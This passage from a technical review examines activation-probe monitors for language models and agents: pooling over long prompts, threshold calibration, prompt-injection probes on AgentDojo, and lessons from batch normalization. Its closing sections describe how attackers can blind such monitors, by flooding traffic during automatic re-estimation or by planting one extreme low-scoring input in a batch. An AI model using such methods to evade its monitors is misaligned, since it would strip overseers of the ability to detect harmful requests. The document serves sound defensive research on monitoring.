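Averaging the token scores causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 5 and each surrounding token scores −1. The mean is −0.4 in a 200-token prompt, but −0.994 in a 20,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the passage. Cunningham and colleagues say this dilution is why mean probes do worse on long inputs.

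A threshold on the mean token score depends on length even for benign prompts, because random differences between tokens average out in longer text. If tokens are independent, the standard deviation of the mean score is ten times smaller at 20,000 tokens than at 200. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on the long prompts would be only 0.23 standard deviations above the average for the short ones and would flag 41% of them.

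Other pooling rules, such as the moving average described earlier, detect runs of high-scoring tokens. The rolling-window rule, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes, averages the scores over each fixed-length window of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The table shows how each rule scores harmful passages of different lengths in a 20,000-token prompt, using the same token scores as before.

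| Length of passage | Maximum | Moving average | Ten-token window | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −1.00 |
| 5 tokens | 5 | 4.8 | 2.0 | −1.00 |
| 20 tokens | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.99 |

A single stray token now has less effect, and a 20-token passage keeps its full score. Both rules still take the highest value over all positions, so a threshold set on short prompts produces more false alarms on long ones. But smoothing lowers the peaks in benign text. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation about two thirds lower than that of a single score, so the operator can set a threshold suited to long prompts and still detect the 20-token passage.

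Some probes learn how to pool. An attention probe computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, gives each of several "heads" its own direction v, finds the highest-scoring token for each head, and adds the results:

score = max(v₁ · y) + max(v₂ · y) + …

Here y is a token's activation after a small neural network transforms it, and each maximum covers all tokens in the prompt. The heads can therefore select different parts of a long prompt, but every term in the sum can grow as the prompt gets longer.

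### Long prompts in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these designs on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. The researchers held several kinds of input out of training and threshold selection.

| Kind of input | Training | Threshold selection | Test |
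|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmless and harmful | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

Even the ordinary prompts differed between stages, since those used to select the threshold were unrelated to coding and the test set's were all about it. The researchers built the long prompts by adding GitHub repositories to short requests. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

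Instead of fixing an FPR, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the selection data. Their stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because the selection data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, the threshold minimized

(50 · FPR + 5 · share of attacks missed) / 55

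Under this rule, a threshold can add one percentage point of false alarms only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. The rule doesn't mention long or multi-turn inputs, so the test shows how well a threshold set on short prompts transfers to them. The table gives error rates for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Classifier | FPR, short | FPR, long | Missed, long | FPR, multi-turn | Missed, multi-turn | Missed, jailbreaks |
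|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
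| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The two linear probes behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. Their FPRs on short prompts were almost equal, but on long prompts the mean probe missed nearly every attack and the moving-average probe raised false alarms 13 times as often as on short ones. Its FPR on long prompts was still far below the 63% or so expected from a hundredfold increase in length if token scores were independent, so scores within a prompt must be strongly correlated. That correlation can't be relied on to keep the FPR low, however. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads had an FPR of 1.1% on short prompts and 82.1% on long ones.

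In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long contexts but missed 87.9% of the attacks. They describe it as raising too many false alarms on such inputs, but the results look more like averaging over a long input diluting the signal from an attack. Computing the attention-weighted average within ten-token windows and taking the highest reduced the misses to 3.0%, with a false positive rate of 1.2%, even though this probe had seen no long prompts in training. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs found one with similar results, which had a false positive rate of 1.7% and missed 4.8% of long attacks.

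Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as better pooling, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations did not fit into the accelerators' memory. Better pooling is a practical substitute for operators who can't afford this.

Pooling helped much less with the other shifts. The rolling-window probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs varied training data as well as a better probe design. Only 41 of their 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might well help. But the clearest evidence that varied data helps is the attention probe's improvement on long prompts.

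Some of these rates rest on few examples. All the FPRs for multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 harmless conversations and that each false alarm adds 1.6 percentage points. The study's summary scores can be reproduced from the separate error rates with a weight of 2 on missed attacks, but not with the stated weight of 5. Operators should therefore look at the separate rates, especially since the right weights differ between products.

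The weight given to missed attacks strongly affects the error rates. The researchers first set it to 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the rolling-window probe, the change reduced the share of missed attacks from 10.0% to 3.0% on long attacks and from 69.6% to 42.5% on rewritten attacks, but increased the FPR on long prompts from 0.4% to 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when the score falls outside the two thresholds and sends prompts with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The researchers got these figures by trying many thresholds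 and plotting the test results. A pair of thresholds fixed on short prompts might send a very different share of long prompts to Flash.

The study covers only inputs to the model. It does not test whether a monitor can flag an agent partway through a run.

### What counts as one false alarm

When an agent works on a task, it may read a dozen files and take many actions, and the monitor can score each of them. An alarm at any step may stop the task or bring in a reviewer. Gao therefore defines an alarm unit, the independent task, request or run on which an alarm uses up part of the false-alarm budget. If a benign unit has n steps and each step raises a false alarm independently with probability p, the chance of at least one is

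FPR per unit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% false positive rate (FPR) and false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Without independence, the rate for ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, if the same runs raise false alarms at every step, to 50%, if no run raises more than one. An operator can't tell from the FPR per step where in this range the monitor will fall, however many individual steps they score.

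The remedy is to calibrate on whole inputs or runs. The operator takes the monitor's highest score on each benign run, then sets the threshold at a quantile of those maxima. If a run has ten independent steps, a 5% false-positive rate per run allows about 0.5% per step.

*AgentDecept* measures detections per run but false positives per turn, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Its falsification probe has an AUROC of 0.979 and, at a threshold set for a 5% FPR on neutral turns, caught all 37 runs that contained falsification. An honest run of 20 independent turns would have a 64% chance of being flagged at that threshold, and the benchmark allows up to 60 turns. The activations also came from GLM-4.7-Flash reading transcripts that Gemini models had written, so the probe didn't monitor the model that was acting.

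Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calibrated several steps together in *Doomed from the Start*. Their probes predict whether an agent will fail at its task, so that the system can stop the run early and save computing power. Stopping a run that would have succeeded is equivalent to a false alarm. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, the pair lets through 98% when both stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones.

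Ruan and colleagues gave each of the first six rounds its own threshold. They tried many combinations on separate validation tasks and kept only those that let enough successful runs survive all six checks. In all 24 test configurations, the share of successful runs that survived was within one standard deviation of its target. In a text-based crafting game, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the agent and a target of 90% survival, this approach saved 60.2% of the generated tokens, while setting the same survival target for every round saved only 8.3%. The test tasks came from the same two environments as the calibration tasks, so the study shows that thresholds can be coordinated across steps but doesn't test whether they transfer to a new environment.

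### Gao's test on injected instructions

Gao tested thresholds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated banking, office, travel and Slack applications. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads, such as a request in a bill to send money to another account. Gao ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent ten times on each case. In each run, the monitor scored the agent's first request after reading the planted text and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction.

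Each alarm unit was one case with all ten of its attempts, so the scores within a unit came from retries, not consecutive steps. A false alarm means at least one safe attempt scored above the threshold, and a detection means at least one unsafe attempt did. Seventy-five cases had safe attempts and 38 had unsafe ones, including 31 that had both. Gao set the thresholds on 100 calibration cases using the certified rule described earlier.

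| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Last-token activation | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text only | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token activation and text | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

The mean-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the unsafe cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold has to exceed the highest safe score in nearly every calibration case. With up to ten safe attempts per case, those highest scores can exceed the scores of most unsafe attempts.

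The other monitors exceeded the 10% budget, with FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0%. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since Gao calculates that the last-token monitor would raise 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets came from the same four applications but differed in their user tasks, a much smaller change than many deployments will face. The change of tasks was probably the cause, rather than something peculiar to activations, because the text-only monitor exceeded its budget by about as much.

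The number of attempts also changed the result. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the thresholds, the text-only monitor detected 35.7% of unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. The combined monitor detected 14.3%, compared with 2.6%. The single-attempt figures come from only 14 unsafe cases, but they still show that a threshold set for agents that run once may not suit agents that retry.

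In Gao's two tests without agents, the activation monitors stayed within budget. At the 10% budget, the FPR was 2.0% for detecting high-stakes inputs and 8.7% for predicting refusals, although the refusal test shared some requests with the training data. In an exploratory test on refusals, training for performance at low FPRs reduced AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection worse.

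The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 on ST-WebAgentBench, but this browser-agent test had only 23 benign calibration units, too few to certify a threshold. An operator who instead counted the 2,237 scored browser actions in the test set would have thought there was ample data.

The AgentDojo test had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had fixed in advance, so Gao labels its support insufficient. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. The ten-retry test is a stress test and doesn't estimate the FPR of an agent that runs once or of a system that stops at the first alarm. Gao concludes that a good probe doesn't establish that an alarm policy is valid, but explicitly doesn't conclude that activation monitors generally fail.

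### Moving a threshold to a new application

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested threshold transfer on AgentDojo more directly, using six open models. Their probes look for planted instructions in the tool output an agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained each probe on two applications and set its threshold to flag 1% of the normal tool outputs from those applications. They then applied this threshold to the other two applications and compared it with one set on half of each new application's user tasks. The table shows the results for probes trained in the standard way. "Caught" is the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the probe flagged.

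| Model | FPR, old threshold | Caught, old threshold | FPR, new threshold | Caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 73% | 2% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% | 61% | 2% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 11% | 91% | 3% | 99% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4% | 87% | 2% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 97% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 35% | 2% | 40% |

The old thresholds flagged 2% to 11% of normal outputs instead of 1%, and resetting them reduced this to between 1% and 3%. For four models, resetting both lowered the false positive rate and raised detection. Changing a single threshold can't do this for one probe in one application, because lowering the false positive rate requires raising the threshold, which can't increase detection. The old thresholds must therefore have been too low in some cases and too high in others, which a figure pooled over applications doesn't show.

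The benign data for this repair are easy to collect because they require no examples of attacks, but they must cover enough different tasks. AgentDojo has only about 100 user tasks across its four applications, so half of one application's tasks is a small sample. In one test on applications seen in training, a Gemma probe with a threshold set to flag 1% of normal outputs on half of the tasks flagged 16% on the other half. All these rates are per tool output, and the rate per run would be higher.

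A text-only filter's threshold failed in the opposite direction, because it was far too strict for new applications. The filter, a simple word-count classifier, caught a median of 38% of successful attacks in new applications when it used a threshold from the training applications, compared with 87% when Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the new application's traffic.

### Probes that respond to the position in a run

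These injection probes read the activation at a single token, so they do no pooling, but length can still affect their scores. The standard training data contain only attacked runs. Positive examples come from just after the agent reads an injection, and negative examples come from earlier or later in the same runs. Because injections tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer, a probe may learn to use length as a clue.

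Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven simple statistics, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. The classifier had no access to the model or the words, but it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They also compared each attacked moment with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. At the default threshold of 0.5, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in familiar applications. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection.

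Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data was the main step in reducing these false-alarm rates to 17% and 11% at the default threshold. At the stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs, the difference between the probes was smaller because most clean twins scored below the threshold anyway. In new applications, with the threshold set on local traffic, the standard probes caught a median of 87% of successful attacks, compared with 74% for the improved probes.

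Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give a similar warning in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, which tests a probe on one vision-language model doing recorded web tasks from screenshots. They compared the probe with a simple baseline, and compared attacked inputs with harmless visual changes at the same step. They concluded that a high AUROC between clean and attacked inputs does not by itself show that a probe detects malicious content. An operator can run the same kind of check by scoring benign runs at the steps where attacks usually occur and reporting the FPR separately for early and late steps.

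The labels in both studies mark whether an injection is present, not whether the agent obeys it. Kale and Vishwanath also used only one benchmark and did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. Their figures for new applications are based on 111 to 318 successful attacks per model, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

### When an attack changes the ranking

Resetting the threshold helps only if the probe still ranks harmful cases above benign ones. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes only on attack-free AgentDojo runs to detect incorrect tool calls. They tested the probes on new tasks, without attacks and under three kinds of attack. They report AUROCs but no thresholds.

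For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 without attacks and stayed about the same or rose slightly when attackers planted instructions or tampered with tools. Under an attack called system override, it fell to 0.431, which means incorrect actions scored below correct ones slightly more often than not, and no threshold could make the score useful. The AUROC fell less under the same attack for the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B (to 0.575) and GLM-4.6V-Flash (to 0.621).

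A simple measure of Qwen2.5-14B's uncertainty about the tokens in its tool call could still help detect these errors under system override, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.736 without attacks. An operator could use it as a second signal, but it would need its own threshold and test. The probes' weights and standardization statistics both came from benign runs. Bhandari and Lingthep did not vary the two separately, so their results don't show whether updating the stored means and standard deviations would have restored any of the lost accuracy.

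## Re-estimating normalization statistics: the evidence from batch normalization

Bhandari and Lingthep's results do not show whether new means and standard deviations would have helped their probes under attack. Since 2016, computer-vision researchers have studied a similar fix in image classifiers that use batch normalization, a step that standardizes values inside the network. They found that new statistics can restore much of the accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar images, but can also make a working classifier worse.

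### How batch normalization works

An image classifier has many layers, each with a set of channels that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. Batch normalization standardizes every channel separately. For a channel's value x, it computes

y = γ · (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here m and v are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are numbers learned in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, m and v come from the current batch of images, and the software keeps a running average of both. After training, the network normally uses these stored averages, so its output for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

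Suppose a channel has Gaussian values, a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0. On clear photographs, its standardized values are centred on 0, so half of them are positive. In fog, the raw values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing them with the stored statistics gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so only 2.3% are positive. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the channel almost always outputs zero in fog. Recomputing m and v on foggy photographs centres the values on 0 again, but it can't recover information lost to the fog.

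In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed this repair, which they called AdaBN. They suspected that a network's weights encode the differences between classes, while its normalization statistics encode the traits of a particular image source. To check, they took batches of 64 images from two datasets with the same classes and computed one layer's means and variances for each batch. A linear classifier given only these statistics could identify which dataset a batch came from almost perfectly.

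AdaBN replaces every stored mean and variance with values computed on the new images and leaves the weights unchanged. It helped most on satellite images. A cloud detector trained on one satellite's images scored 39.0% on a second satellite's images and 14.5% on a third's, measured by the overlap between predicted and true cloud regions. AdaBN raised these scores to 64.5% and 29.7%. On Office-31, a set of object photographs from three sources, average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the six transfers between sources.

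### The gains on corrupted images

Two groups tested the idea in 2020 on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed the statistics on all images with the same corruption. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, from 39.2% to 50.7%. Every model family they took from a standard software library also improved.

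Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the normalization statistics on each batch just before prediction. Batches of about 100 images were enough, and larger ones added little. Reusing the statistics from the first batch of each corruption on all later batches was only marginally worse, so most of the gain came from matching the kind of image rather than the exact images in the batch. This suggests that a monitor's operator could estimate new statistics once, on a sample that people have checked, and then freeze them.

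The distance between the old and new statistics also helps predict how much accuracy falls. Schneider and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two. Within a single type of corruption, the line estimated accuracy to within 1 to 2 percentage points. When they fitted it on one corruption and applied it to others of the same category, the error was 5 to 15 points. An operator can compute such a distance without labels, and it is more informative than Biswas's measure of unfamiliarity, which was near its maximum on every dataset. But the operator would have to measure how distance relates to error for each monitor, and probably for each kind of shift.

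### Where re-estimation hurt

Nado and colleagues also tested ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original ImageNet. Recomputing the normalization statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics were still right for these images, so the new ones mainly added sampling error. Schneider and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on the same dataset shrank toward zero as the batch grew, which supports this explanation.

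Mixed inputs cause a different problem, because one mean can't suit several kinds of image. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, the benefit of new statistics almost vanished. Nado and colleagues were more positive about mixtures, but they measured how closely the classifier's confidence matched its actual accuracy. New statistics still improved that match with up to 19 corruptions at once.

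*Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) reports losses on three more benchmarks, with a far larger loss on one of them. Each benchmark is a collection of images from several sources, and the researchers trained on all sources but one and tested on the one left out. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, all for ResNet-50.

| Test images | Study | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, new statistics |
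|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time | Schneider and colleagues | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| Shuffled corruptions | Schneider and colleagues | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-v2 | Nado and colleagues | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| VLCS, unseen source | You and colleagues | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| PACS, unseen source | You and colleagues | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| Office-Home, unseen source | You and colleagues | 66.5% | 63.9% |

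Small batches don't fully explain these losses, since You et al. saw inferior results under large shifts even with batches of 200. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between the new statistics and the network's weights, which were learned with the old ones. In one test, they trained a fresh classifier on the network's features, and it made fewer errors when the features were computed with the new statistics. The features still contained the useful information, but the old classifier no longer fitted them. Similarly, changing the standardization beneath a fixed probe could make the probe worse, even though a retrained one would do better.

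Very broad training data can also remove the need for new statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested a large model pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Re-estimation raised its corruption error, a score that divides a model's errors by those of an older network, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues found that performance also fell in a model pretrained on 300 million images, probably because many of those images already resembled the corrupted ones. It is unclear whether this applies to monitors, because the underlying language model was trained on an enormous range of text, but a probe's means and standard deviations may come from fewer than 2,000 prompts.

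### Mixing old and new statistics

A compromise is to treat the stored statistics as if they came from N extra images and average them with those of the n new images. Schneider and colleagues use

m = N / (N + n) · m_old + n / (N + n) · m_new

and the same weights for the variance. With N = 16 and a single new image, the old mean keeps 94% of the weight. Even this small correction reduced ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%, compared with 62.2% when the statistics came entirely from a large sample. Without the old statistics, it took about eight images just to match the uncorrected model. For fewer than 32 new images, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128.

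You and colleagues instead fix the weight of the old statistics at 0.9 for classifying images and 0.7 for labelling the parts of a scene. In a test that moved from synthetic to real street scenes, this raised the score from 28.4% to 43.9% without any training. With batches of 64 images, a weight of 0.9 corresponds to N = 576, far above the range that Schneider and colleagues suggest for small samples. The two studies tested different shifts, and an operator can't choose the weight from the sample size alone because the best weight also depends on how large the shift is.

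### Batches with an unusual mix of classes

Most of these experiments drew their batches at random from a test set with many classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined batches that are small, combine several kinds of shift or contain an unusual mix of classes. It tested several methods of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use. One of them, Tent, recomputes the normalization statistics and also adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident.

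When heavily corrupted images arrived sorted by class, Tent reduced a batch-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 2.1%. In a batch containing only dogs, the batch mean includes whatever the dogs have in common, so subtracting it removes evidence that they are dogs. This explains only part of the drop, because Tent also changes γ and β.

On the same sorted images, Tent raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3%. That model uses layer normalization, which standardizes each input by itself and so doesn't depend on the batch. But when the images came from a mixture of 15 severe corruptions, Tent cut the transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5%. Niu and colleagues trace such failures to a collapse in which the model assigns nearly every image to one class.

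### Separate statistics for attacks

If ordinary and hostile inputs need different statistics, a network could store a set for each. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tried this with adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes designed to mislead a classifier. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images with shared statistics classified 20.9% of images correctly under a strong attack. Training on adversarial images alone raised this to 39.2%. Training on both kinds, with shared weights but separate normalization for each, gave 38.3%. The shared statistics, more than the clean images themselves, had therefore caused the weakness.

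The running means and variances for clean and adversarial images were clearly different, and tended to be larger for adversarial images. When it used the clean set of statistics, the network was as accurate on clean images as one trained only on clean images. But it has to use the right set for each image without being told whether the image is adversarial. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) raises the same difficulty and removes batch normalization altogether.

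The difficulty is worse for a safety monitor, because it would have to detect jailbreaks before it could standardize them with their own statistics, and detecting them is already its task. Separate statistics are more practical for differences the operator already knows about, such as whether a request came from a coding tool or a general chatbot.

### A few inputs can change the result for others

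When normalization statistics are computed from live batches, one user's input can affect another user's result. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) shows that attackers who control a small share of a batch can make a classifier mislabel unaltered images submitted by others.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, because an attacker can move the mean any distance by changing a single value. Adding L to one of n values moves the mean by L/n, whereas the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In tests on three sets of corrupted images, this change made seven adaptation methods more resistant to attack and reduced their accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

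Filtering out uncertain predictions was a weaker defence. In tests where attackers controlled 20% of each batch, at least 15% of the images left after filtering were malicious, because attack images tended to get confident predictions.

MedBN measures spread by averaging the squared distances from the median, so a single extreme value can still inflate its estimate without limit. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but substantially reduced ordinary accuracy.

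### What work in 2025 and 2026 changed

Recent studies still find that new statistics help on average. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that statistics updated in use did better overall than fixed ones from training. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested 75 combinations of corruption and severity on small images, with 10,000 images in each. New statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average, and Tent's further adjustments brought the gain to 13.3. But each method they tried was worse than no adaptation in six or seven of the 75 cases, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast on which the original model was already at least 90% accurate. Because applying the repair routinely can damage a system that was working, it needs a test for whether anything has shifted.

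Researchers have also become more critical of normalizing with the test batch. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that experiments commonly use batches of 200 and calls reliance on batch size unrealistic. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) gives each method an unlabelled preview of the new kind of image, and its main tests forbid normalizing with the evaluation batch. The preview is similar to a calibration set that an operator would collect before launch.

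*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the recent method most like a monitor's standardization. It takes a vision transformer's final embeddings, which go into a linear classifier, and subtracts their average over the new inputs. On ImageNet-C, an average over only 64 images raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. The shift in the embeddings was largely the same for every image. With strong noise, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a noisy image and its clean original was −0.44, and subtracting one shared vector raised it to about 0.5. The theory behind NEO assumes that all classes are equally common. Averaging over a single class still improved accuracy on the other 999, but none of these tests involved a class as rare as harmful requests.

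### Where the analogy with language models holds

*Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that batch-normalization repairs do not directly extend to transformers, which typically use other kinds of normalization. Language models are transformers, and most use either RMSNorm (the per-token scaling in Gemma 2) or layer normalization, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries before scaling. Both are calculated separately for each token, so these models have no stored averages that could become outdated.

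Distribution shift can still affect its activations. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalization, and these did only slightly better on corrupted images than the ordinary version with stored statistics. With re-estimated statistics, the ordinary version did much better than both. The shift also affected the versions without batch normalization, but they had no stored statistics that a developer could replace.

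An activation monitor's stored normalization constants, such as a probe's means and standard deviations or the scale inside an SAE, are in the monitor itself. The mismatch occurs at one point near the output, whereas AdaBN corrects every layer. Evidence on correcting only a late layer is mixed. It worked for NEO, but when Nado and colleagues updated only the last of many normalization layers, the classifier did worse than with stored statistics throughout. They also built a network with a single normalization layer, just before the final linear layer. Updating that layer kept most of the benefit to the quality of the network's confidence estimates. A monitor is more like this second network because it standardizes only once.

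A more basic difference is that a linear probe gives each input one score, while an image classifier with 1,000 classes gives it one per class. Replacing the probe's stored means subtracts one fixed vector from every standardized activation, so every score changes by the same amount, as in Shire and Kim's simulated attack. This has the same effect as moving the threshold. It might repair the FPR, but it leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't repair a ranking failure. In the image classifier, each class has its own weights, so the same subtraction raises some classes relative to others and can correct wrong answers. NEO's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't carry over to a monitor with a single score.

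Re-estimating normalization statistics does need less data than recomputing the threshold as a quantile. Suppose the benign scores have shifted but kept a Gaussian shape and the same spread. With 100 new benign prompts, the error in the estimated mean is about a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold meant for a 1% FPR would then have a true FPR between about 0.6% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. Using the highest of the 100 scores as the threshold gives a range of 0.03% to 3.6%. But the narrower range depends on the scores staying Gaussian. If the new prompts include a few unusually high-scoring ones, they will barely change the mean.

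New standard deviations are riskier because they change the relative weight of the numbers in the activation. If one of them varies a tenth as much in the new sample, perhaps because every prompt uses the same template, dividing by its new standard deviation multiplies its influence by ten, which can improve or worsen the ranking. Changing an SAE's scale can also alter the ranking, because the SAE applies its biases and firing cut-offs after the scaling.

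### The class-mix trap

A threshold can fail even when the new statistics are computed correctly, if they come from a different mix of harmful and benign inputs than the original ones. Suppose a monitor uses a single number from the activation, with a mean of 0 on benign inputs and 2 on harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the developers compute their statistics on a balanced training set, the overall mean is 1. The variance is 2, which is the variance within each group (1) plus the squared distance of each group's mean from the overall mean (also 1), so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

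A 1% FPR requires a threshold of 2.33 in the original units. In standardized units this is

(2.33 − 1) / 1.41 = 0.94

The operator now re-estimates the statistics on live traffic, of which 1% is harmful. The mean falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 1.02. If the standardized threshold stays at 0.94, its value in the original units becomes

0.02 + 0.94 × 1.02 = 0.98

About 16% of benign inputs exceed 0.98, so the FPR rises from 1% to 16% although the benign inputs have not changed. The TPR rises from 37% to 85%, which might look like an improvement in a test that measures only detection. Updating the mean but keeping the old standard deviation would still give an FPR of about 9%.

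The error is in the opposite direction when harmful inputs become more common. Suppose the developers computed the original statistics on traffic with 1% harmful inputs and set the threshold for a 1% FPR, and the monitor then automatically re-estimates its statistics during a wave of attacks.

| Harmful share of recent traffic | Threshold in original units | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
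| 10% | 2.84 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 4.20 | 0.001% | 1.4% |

As more attacks arrive, the monitor scores them as more normal. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many harmful requests at once.

One carefully chosen input can have a similar effect in a small batch. Suppose the monitor standardizes each batch of 200 benign prompts by the batch's mean and standard deviation, with a threshold of 2.33 in standardized units. An attacker replaces one of the prompts with text that scores −20. The batch mean falls only to −0.1, but the standard deviation rises to 1.73, which moves the threshold to 3.9 in the original units. For harmful inputs standardized with these statistics, the TPR falls from 37% to less than 3%. The planted text doesn't trigger the monitor because its score is so low. Replacing the mean with a median, as MedBN does, wouldn't help, because the threshold rises due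 to the larger standard deviation.

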